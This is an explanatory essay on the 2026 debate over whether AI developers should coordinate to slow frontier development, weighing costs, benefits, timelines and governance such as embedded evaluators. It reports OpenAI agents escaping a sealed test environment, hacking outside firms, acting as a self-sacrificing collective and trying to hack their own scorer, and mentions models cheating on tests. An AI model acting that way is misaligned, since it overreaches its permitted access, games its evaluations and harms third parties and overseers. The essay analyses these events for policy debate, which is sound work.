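# Is It Worth AI Developers Coordinating to Slow Down if Governance Is Needed Anyway?

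## The question and the terms it uses

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete to build the next ones first. Some people who worry about where this leads want the companies to agree to slow down. They argue that the world will need rules, tests and inspections for advanced AI anyway, so an agreement would add less extra work than it seems to. They also argue that it would do some good even if a few companies or countries stayed out. Their opponents answer that the companies most willing to slow down are the ones that worry most about safety, so an agreement among them would give the advantage to everyone else.

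### Developers and timelines

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese companies are not far behind. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A developer's *lead* is how many months it is ahead of its best competitor. A group of developers can also have a lead, measured against the best developer outside the group, and much of the dispute is about who would lose their lead.

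*Timelines* are probabilistic estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a given level of capability. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* (2022), an interview with Michael Trazzi, the researcher Katja Grace described how her group, AI Impacts, collects them. The group wrote to half the researchers with papers at two large machine-learning conferences, and roughly 15% replied. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were given the years and estimated the probabilities. A separate set of respondents answered a question that sounds nearly the same, about the automation of all occupations, and gave much later dates. It is therefore useful to check exactly what the forecaster is predicting in any timeline.

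A slowdown is an attempt to lengthen timelines. They could shorten abruptly through *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable models, which then do the same. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In a July statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts thought an "intelligence explosion" plausible within two years.

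### Slowing, pausing and delaying

*Slowing*, which the companies now tend to call *pacing*, means deliberately reducing the rate at which AI models become more capable, without stopping. A *pause* is a temporary stop to training or research that makes models more capable. OpenAI gave an example of each in the summer of 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. In August the company said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

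Delaying a release is different from delaying training, though people often confuse the two. A developer that delays a release has already trained the model but is keeping it from customers, which protects the public from any harm customers might have done with it. The developer's staff can still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, so a release delay need not slow frontier development at all. If the developer delays training instead, the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can misuse it, steal it or lose control of it during the delay.

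In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had broken out of the sealed system in which it was testing them, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other firms, all to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. A later release date would not have prevented this, because the agents were still being tested and had not been released to customers.

A *waiting period* falls somewhere between the two kinds of delay. It is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later models. The model exists, and may even be on sale, but the waiting period interrupts recursive self-improvement.

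All of these differ from *governance*, meaning the rules, tests, audits, reporting and enforcement that constrain how people build and use AI. One recent form of governance is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside safety assessor with access to a developer's systems much like an employee's. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would admit such evaluators whether or not its competitors did, and OpenAI then said it would give outside evaluators access too. An embedded evaluator doesn't by itself slow development. The argument for coordination starts with what happens after the evaluator finds a problem.

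### The argument for coordinating

The argument has three steps. The first is that frontier AI needs governance regardless of how fast it should be developed. Many people who doubt that development should slow down accept this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers, decide which of them must make a case that their systems are safe, and judge whether the case is good enough. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, goes further in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks it reasonable to ask AI companies for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party has certified them.

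If that much governance is coming anyway, a slowdown should be judged by its *added cost*, meaning what it costs beyond the governance that would exist without it. The two overlap, though. Mowshowitz writes that until the July breach he would have opposed making companies slow down for the sake of it, as premature, but would already have supported making any company that fails its safety requirements pause frontier training until it passes. Such a rule is a form of governance that can also lead to a pause.

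Another claim is that governance works only if developers have room to wait. A bad test result is useful if someone can act on it, and engineers need time to find the fault, fix it and test again. A company that expects a rival to overtake it in that time has a reason not to look very hard for faults. Anthropic has acknowledged this pressure in its own case. Under its earlier policy, a model that reached a higher capability threshold would trigger very costly safety measures or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that one justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. This is evidence that the incentive existed, but not that Anthropic acted on it.

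Governments also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He notes that in the four years to 2026, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei helps set that pace.

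The last step concerns *partial coordination*, an agreement to slow that covers only some of the relevant developers or countries. Supporters hold that it can still help. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) criticizes the habit of treating any rule that would miss some dangerous project as worthless, since such a rule could still have some effect. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this. Carlsmith also thinks limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, would begin with just the United States and China.

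"Partial" can describe very different agreements. An agreement among ten executives could leave out most of China's developers. A deal between the two governments would cover nearly every frontier developer, but would presumably be far harder to get. An argument that works for one agreement may therefore fail for another.

### The objection

The main reply is that when careful developers slow down, less careful ones catch up. A *less careful developer* is one that would take fewer safety precautions than those considering a slowdown. Suppose a careful company has a six-month lead over a less careful one. If it alone gives up three months to safety work, it is still ahead. If it gives up nine, it is three months behind, and the less careful company has the most capable model in the world. Carlsmith calls the three-month version "burning a lead". A company can burn only the lead it has, which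 may not be much when everyone is racing.

Anthropic makes this objection in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Following this reasoning, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research when it rewrote the policy in February, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

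Taken strictly, this is an objection to slowing down unilaterally, and it supports an agreement if one is possible. Anthropic draws the same conclusion, and its policy includes commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The objection counts against coordination only if any achievable agreement would leave out the developers who matter most. Amodei made that stronger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that if every company in the democratic countries slowed, whether by mutual agreement or by government decree, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. By September he was calling for a slowdown himself, and for democratic countries to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

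People also disagree about which companies and countries count as less careful. According to Carlsmith, one thing that keeps a race going is that each side expects its own AI to be safer than its competitor's. Berkowitz reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's September appeal as a case for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic.

### Where the dispute comes from

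People have long worried about the speed of AI research, but the present argument took shape in 2022. That August, Scott Alexander published a post called *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He opens by asking the reader to imagine oil companies and Greenpeace as one happy "fossil fuel community" whose members go to the same parties (the opening is reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22*, 2022). He thought AI safety was like that. Many people in the field believed that AI with the wrong goals could end the world and that delay was the best hope, yet two of the biggest safety teams were inside the two companies doing most to advance the technology. Alexander asked why people in the field didn't treat those companies as environmentalists treat Exxon.

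Grace summarises the reasons he gave. One was that a campaign by safety-minded people would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies, so reckless ones would win the arms race. Coordination was the obvious remedy, but coordinating the whole world on anything seemed wildly difficult, and some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. The remaining reason was that agitating against the companies would mean turning on friends, whose friendship helped to keep safety on the agenda where the models were being built.

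Readers took Scott Alexander's post as a case against slowing AI, which annoyed him. In September 2022 he called it "an overview of different opinions", in a passage that Scene Wiki's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* preserves. The following March, he wrote more bluntly about slowing AI in *Open Thread 268*, saying "I'm not against it" and that he had only been trying to explain the state of the discussion. The best-known list of objections to slowing AI therefore comes from someone who did not endorse its conclusion. That doesn't weaken the objections, but it is a mistake to cite Alexander as an authority for them.

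Grace's full reply appeared on 22 December 2022. In it she counts three different things as slowing down dangerous AI:

- reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as would happen if funding fell;
- moving people and money away from the work that leads most directly to dangerous systems and towards other work;
- halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean for good.

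AI companies currently use "slowing" to mean general deceleration. The term doesn't cover moving effort elsewhere, which could leave the total amount of AI research unchanged, or halting a category of work, which is a conditional pause. Someone can consistently favour one of these three and oppose another, and a fair amount of the disagreement since 2022 has been between people who had different ones in mind.

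Grace answered the arms-race worry by pointing out that winning an ordinary arms race doesn't kill the winner, and she built some simple payoff models to show how much difference this makes. On coordination, she observed that countries had mostly refrained from human cloning without any explicit agreement. On friendship with AI researchers, she noted that many of them were worried too. The median respondent in her group's survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. She was unsure whether any near-term attempt to slow AI was a good idea, though she tentatively guessed yes, and she mainly wanted people to think about the subject before dismissing it.

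### Why it became a practical question

For three years this was mainly an argument among researchers and bloggers, but in 2026 it reached the people who could act on it. In April Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The breach at OpenAI followed in July. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By mid-September Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said publicly that the pace should come down. Alexander's objection about friendship has held up less well than his other two.

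### What would settle it

Deciding whether coordination is worth it requires knowing what researchers, governments and the public would do with the extra months, and what people would lose by getting the benefits of AI later. It also requires an estimate of the extra effort and expense, which depend on how much of the necessary testing and checking would exist without a slowdown.

Another question is how other developers would respond. If only some developers slow down, how quickly do the others catch up, and does a less careful developer take the lead? Do rivals who see others slowing down do the same, or do they try to get ahead? The answers may depend on the method, because a waiting period and a limit on computing power work differently, and a method that delays development by three weeks is hard to compare with one that delays it by three years. Developers have made some agreements with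 one another and with governments, and this short record is the only direct evidence of what such agreements achieve.

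## What extra time buys and what delay costs

Delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time well. One obvious use is alignment research, which studies how to make AI models pursue the goals their developers intend and how to tell whether they do. Carlsmith's basic argument is that safety work takes time, and developers who don't have enough of it at one stage will build the next models without knowing whether those models are safe. He expects AI models to do much of this research, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but he thinks the amount of time the models have still matters. They would also need computing power, so an agreement to slow down would have to leave them some.

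More time also allows more thorough outside checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants embedded evaluators to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes station among a bank's staff.

People who maintain software have a more urgent use for a few extra months. Attackers with a model as capable as Claude Mythos could find flaws that human experts have missed, so maintainers need to fix those flaws and get users to install the fixes first. Keeping such a model from the public gives maintainers some of that time.

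Legislators and the public are slower still. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. Larsen wants the most dangerous stretch of development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The group argues that a longer timeline would give governments time to make policy and lessen mass job losses and the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries.

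Grace adds that many unplanned things can happen in a year. Countries that can't work together now may be able to later, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. Even a one-year delay might give the public enough time to start demanding a longer one. She also notes that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, only a tiny fraction of which has to go toward something useful. These are reasons to delay almost any disaster, and they are weaker than a specific plan for the time because politics can also get worse.

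### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense at the time, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world, and they weren't capable of significant deception or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

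Two things persuaded him that developers should now slow down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly through recursive self-improvement. He fears that this process, if unchecked, could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other is the July breach at OpenAI, which Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). In his account, a swarm of AI agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. Without being told to, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, and individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the system that was scoring their performance.

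Nobody was hurt in the incident, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a later swarm that is just as badly aligned but more capable. He thinks that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also rejects the idea that this was one company's blunder, since similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

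The incident is good evidence that a frontier developer's agents could be seriously misaligned in the summer of 2026. It is much weaker evidence for the six-to-twelve-month forecast, which depends on how quickly capabilities grow and on whether alignment stays as bad as it was in July. It fairly clearly gives researchers something to work on that they couldn't have gotten from a model too weak to break out of anything. They can examine what the agents did, try to reproduce it and see whether a change in training stops it.

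But Amodei's comparison with bacteria applies only to alignment research. Legislation and public debate didn't have to wait for capable models, and a slowdown in 2023 would have given them an extra year too. He includes public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down today, so by his own reasoning a slowdown in 2023 would have had some value, even if he is right that it would have taught researchers little.

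### Is a year or two enough?

Amodei claims that even one or two extra years gained by slowing down before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. He went a bit further in November, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He rejects the popular picture of AI risk as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

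Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His group, the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and Lifland calls the companies' plans nebulous. In Plan A, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) would like to see instead and describe in *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

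The two sides also disagree about how to begin. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first or the world to lose AI's benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

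Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because work that would "greatly reduce" the risk might not make it "very small." Suppose two years of hard work cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Both Amodei and Lifland would have wanted those two years, and Amodei could fairly say that the risk had greatly fallen. Lifland could still fairly object that nobody should accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

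The rest of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If the main problems are faults that researchers can already see in today's models, such as cheating on tests, a year or two of concentrated work might fix many of them. If superintelligence will go wrong in ways that weaker models don't, even extensive information about weaker models is less useful. Amodei's essays do little to show which is true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgment that he has no measurements to support.

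Nobody has measured how quickly the risk falls with time spent on safety, so the published figures are informed guesses. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, which includes a ten-year delay. Carlsmith thinks it would be quite easy to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by up to a percentage point a year for at least several years, though maybe not for decades. He assumes that the risk starts out moderately high and that the easiest discoveries come first. If so, the first years of a slowdown are the most valuable, and he thinks they are also the years an international agreement could most plausibly deliver.

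How much time is needed also depends on who will do the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, don't think today's humans are clever enough to solve alignment, and would use the time to create more intelligent ones. Carlsmith expects this plan to take more than a decade, far longer than an extra two years, because biologists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at the speed of a human brain.

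In practice, the disagreement matters less for the first year than for what comes after. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a measure they think would gain about a year. They say a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something that lasts. Someone who thought a year or two would be enough could support the same measure for a different reason.

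### Saving the time for later

If developers can slow down only by a limited amount, they might do better to slow down later. Safety research could be more productive when it uses more advanced AI, so a year of delay now may be worth less than a year just before dangerous systems arrive. Grace listed this objection in 2022 without claiming to refute it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since built a mathematical model with this feature in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He divides the future into a period before anyone has AI advanced enough to launch and a period of deliberate waiting afterwards. Before such AI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can probe it directly and use it in their work, so Bostrom assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months. He then assumes about a year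 of fairly fast progress, several years at the earlier moderate rate, and a long period in which very little improves. In many versions of the model, it is best to be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to advanced AI quickly and then pausing before fully deploying it, usually for between a few months and a few years.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that any catastrophe would come at launch, so that a developer can keep a dangerous system in the laboratory for a year and safely learn from it. But the agents in the July incident escaped during a test, before any launch. Bostrom allows that AI just short of the launch point might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make new biological weapons, and in his model this shortens the best pause. The same danger could equally be a reason to start slowing down earlier, before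 anyone has a system that is dangerous to keep.

The objection that developers should save a slowdown for later depends on when "later" is. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that it has more or less arrived. He takes a November assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, of how much AI has sped up AI research inside Anthropic, as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away if nobody slows down. His median estimate is perhaps early 2028. He thinks that in many futures where the leading company doesn't solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or very aggressive slowing within six to twelve months. If he is right, a developer that has been waiting to slow down should start now. If superintelligence is ten years away, the objection still mostly holds.

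Even then, waiting carries a risk that developers won't be able to stop when the time comes. By then, evaluators need to have practiced and governments need to have written the rules. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes", and it is worth doing early regardless of when it is best to slow down. He also thinks it is misleading to imagine one big pause at a well-chosen moment. He would prefer to set safety standards for each new level of capability and let development continue when developers meet them, so the choice between slowing now and slowing later would recur.

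### Stored-up progress and sudden jumps

During a pause in training, factories can keep making chips, and researchers can keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. When the pause ends, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once, and AI might improve more in a few weeks than it otherwise would have in a year. People in the field call this stored-up progress an *overhang*.

Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If algorithms kept improving at that rate during a two-year pause, the requirement would halve three times, and a developer's old chips could then do what would have taken about eight times as many before. The estimate ranges from five to fourteen months per halving, which puts the two-year gain anywhere from about three times to about 28 times. New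 chips would add to this gain. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause that left researchers with less computing power for experiments, although AI-driven research could speed up their progress.

A pause would probably store up some progress, and how dangerous that is depends on how the pause ends. If all restrictions lift on a set date, or the agreement collapses, society has to cope with several years' worth of new capabilities at once, though developers would know more about alignment by then if they had used the time. If the rules instead let capabilities rise one step at a time, the stored-up progress is released gradually. Stored-up progress is therefore a stronger objection to a long pause with no plan for ending it than to slowing down.

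Grace described the reverse of this argument, which favors hurrying now. If the potential for progress grows at a fixed rate, for example because the money available for hardware does, developers who push ahead today use up that potential early and have to go more slowly later. Superintelligence then arrives at the same date as before, but researchers spend more of the time before it with AI that is informative but not yet catastrophic. Grace thought this argument, like the others for speed, was plausible but could go either way, and she knew of no decisive analysis. It has become less plausible since she wrote, because when AI models help to build their successors, faster progress today also speeds up later progress, and nothing forces developers to slow down.

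Another argument for speed is that fast progress is smoother. If everyone builds what they can as soon as they can, it is hard for one developer to get far ahead, and the public has an accurate idea of what AI can do. A secret model two years ahead of anything on sale would be more alarming than the same model in a crowded market. But this is mainly an argument for openness and for keeping developers close together, and an agreement to slow down could also achieve both if it applied to all developers and made them disclose what they had. Rao (2026) reverses the argument in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Grace thought this argument could go either way too, and it still can, but the acceleration Amodei describes hasn't been smooth.

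### What people lose by waiting

Delay would do harm even if every developer complied. The greatest harm is that people would get the benefits of advanced AI later, and some would die waiting. Amodei, who wants to slow down, feels this personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

Bostrom takes this cost more seriously than almost anyone else in the debate. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. On these assumptions, if the only options are to launch immediately or never, launching increases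 life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

That number comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice that supporters of a slowdown are offering. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary and assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually zero if the initial risk is low, and a single-digit number of years if it is higher. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress does too because people die waiting while safety barely improves.

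People can easily overstate how much medical progress a slowdown would postpone. Even with superintelligence, it would take time to put new treatments through trials and get them to billions of people. Bostrom himself makes this point about AI that falls just short of superintelligence. People could also keep using existing models during a slowdown. Grace thinks narrower AI could plausibly do a lot for medicine and longevity, and that moving effort towards it might even speed up progress in both. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that economic output could double every year during the slowdown in Plan A. This growth rate is extraordinary and should be treated as part of a scenario, but his claim shows that supporters of a ten-year delay don't imagine it as a period of stagnation.

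However, a delay can last much longer than its original purpose requires. Grace's examples of technological restraint include the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium. The ban ran from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace uses the ban to show that societies do hold back valuable technologies, but it is equally good evidence that holding them back can do serious harm.

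Companies and their investors would lose money as well, because the whole industry would earn the revenue from better models later than planned. If investors want a return of 10% a year, income that arrives a year late is worth about 9% less to them today. That could be serious for a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres. Amodei says coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage, since an agreement that covered everyone would stop rivals from taking a cautious company's customers, but the agreement would still delay everyone's revenue.

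The data centres needn't stand idle. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under their proposal, the company cuts the capability share to 19%, raises the customers' share to 51%, and puts more into safeguards and safety research, while the idle share stays at 7%. This makes up for the lost revenue only if customers will pay for that much more use of existing models. The proposal also does little about stored-up progress, since the company could move the same chips back to capability research as soon as the agreement ended.

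### Is one more year worth it?

These costs and benefits can be put into one comparison. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *r*, and that a year of safety work would bring this down to *s*. Suppose also that a fraction *d* of the people now alive will die of other causes during the year, and that safe superintelligence would have saved them. The share of people who survive is 1 − *r* if the launch is today, and (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) if it is a year from now. Waiting is better when

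*r* − *s* > *d* × (1 − *s*).

A one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the loss due to deaths from other causes during that year. If the risk falls from 20% to 16%, the gain is four percentage points. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years implies that about 2.5% of people die each year, which makes the loss 2.1 points, so waiting is worthwhile. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, from roughly 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people, which reduces the loss to 0.6 points.

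Someone who cares mainly about future generations can use the same formula, with *d* as the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation during the year. Carlsmith puts this chance at 0.1%, which reduces the loss from a year's delay to less than a tenth of a percentage point. He concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

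Repeating the comparison until another year no longer pays gives the best length of delay:

| What counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year | Risk starts at 20% and falls by a twentieth each year | Risk starts at 5% and falls by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 3 years | no delay | no delay |
| People alive now, Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 8 years | 9 years | 2 years |
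| Survival of civilisation, Carlsmith's background risk | 0.1% | 17 years | 46 years | 11 years |

The starting risks and the rates at which they fall are made up, so the exact numbers of years don't mean much, but the differences between them show that two people could agree about every technical fact and still want opposite policies. In the middle column, where safety progress is slow, a person who counts only people alive now and uses Bostrom's death rate shouldn't wait at all, while a person who counts the whole future should wait 46 years.

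The choice between the two death rates also matters a lot, and Carlsmith's is better for short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population. His 2.5% rate spreads everyone's deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. But much of the world's population is young and most of those deaths are decades away, so the 2.5% rate overstates how many people would die during a delay of a few years. Over several decades, the true rate would rise past 2.5% as people now alive grow old.

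Bostrom tries several other adjustments. Caring less about the distant future makes him more willing to wait, unless life after superintelligence would be far better than life now, in which case it favours an early launch. Aversion to risk also favours waiting. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and they might still refuse if winning also brought one extra year. A model that treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40 years implies that they should accept the bet with the extra year. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours going faster, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this paper. Carlsmith calls ignoring them in a decision about the whole future of humanity "a morally glaring omission", and concern for them is the main reason he would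 accept a longer delay than Bostrom.

Nobody knows the risk or can pick the right launch date in advance, though all of this assumes that somebody can. Another version of Bostrom's model starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the true risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe would fail 30% of the time. Tests like these can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, though they are better at picking out systems that are clearly terrible. Instead of fixing a date, the developers do best to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. In most of his scenarios this leads to a short delay on average, and to a longer one when the system really is dangerous. Bostrom adds that the tests are worth having only if the people in charge are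 willing and able to act on the results.

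## Why governance needed anyway changes the cost of slowing

If governance is needed anyway, the cost of a slowdown should include only what it adds to the cost of that governance. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile then depends on how much of the governance it could reuse, and on whether anyone builds the governance at all.

### Five principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay has the clearest list of what the governance might include. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises his five principles for a US law:

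1. Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and would disclose any serious incidents involving the model.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a model's release, and could also block training or internal use.
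3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, perhaps in the form of a waiting period.
5. Pacing: the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators are kinds of oversight that would be useful at any speed of development. The speed limit and pacing exist only to slow development.

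There is decent evidence that people want the oversight for its own sake. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, three months before he called for a slowdown. His model was the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft without being suspected of trying to slow down aviation. Anthropic had already backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about their safety procedures, tests and incidents. Lifland, who thinks Amodei's slowdown is far too short, supports all three oversight principles.

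Someone could also want the speed rules without much oversight. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation. He points out that slower progress gives society and the people who defend computer systems more time to react, which might reduce the need for burdensome safety rules. If he is right, a slowdown could remove the need for some of the governance assumed to be needed anyway, which would make the cost of slowing even lower.

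The power to block belongs partly in both groups. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a company from deploying a dangerous model. By November he wanted it to be able to stop training and internal use as well. An order to stop training is a pause for one company, so someone who opposes slowing down could accept the June proposal but reject the November one.

Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to make AI safe, the ability to tell how risky it is, and the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Assessments, tests and evaluators mainly improve the second, so a country could have excellent information about the risk but no means of acting on it.

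### What a slowdown could reuse

To enforce a waiting period, for example, a regulator has to know when the developer finished the model, whether it is much more capable than earlier ones, and whether anybody is using it for research before the period ends. Risk assessments at the start of training and of internal use would establish most of the dates. Tests would measure the model's capabilities, and an embedded evaluator could check what staff were doing with it. A country that already had this oversight could add a waiting period without hiring many more inspectors. Amodei made roughly this point in September, when he called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pace.

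A limit on computing power would reuse less of the governance needed anyway. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log everything it runs on its chips, classify each job by whether it helps to make models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. Ordinary safety testing doesn't require records this detailed, so a large part of the expense would be an added cost of slowing down. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

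Still, Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every way of slowing down would benefit from these accounts, because without them a company could obey the rules on some of its chips and hide what it did on the rest. A company could also evade a risk-assessment law by training an unreported model on unreported chips. Larsen and Dean add that if companies build and test the accounting voluntarily, a later law mandating pacing will be quicker to write and work better.

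Domestic governance is harder to reuse for an international slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with domestic regulation and then trying to expand it into international coordination, and they think their domestic proposals are also promising for an international agreement, with some changes. American rules could serve as a model, and American evaluators could presumably report to an international body. But evaluators at OpenAI learn nothing about a laboratory in Beijing, so an agreement with China would need inspection inside China. Almost none of that inspection exists for other reasons, which makes the shared-cost argument much stronger for a slowdown among American companies than for a global one.

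### Embedded evaluators in practice

A slowdown would depend on embedded evaluators more than on any other part of the oversight. Amodei wants them to examine a company's models, verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and report incidents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert in testing frontier models and independent, so they can't own shares in the company they evaluate.

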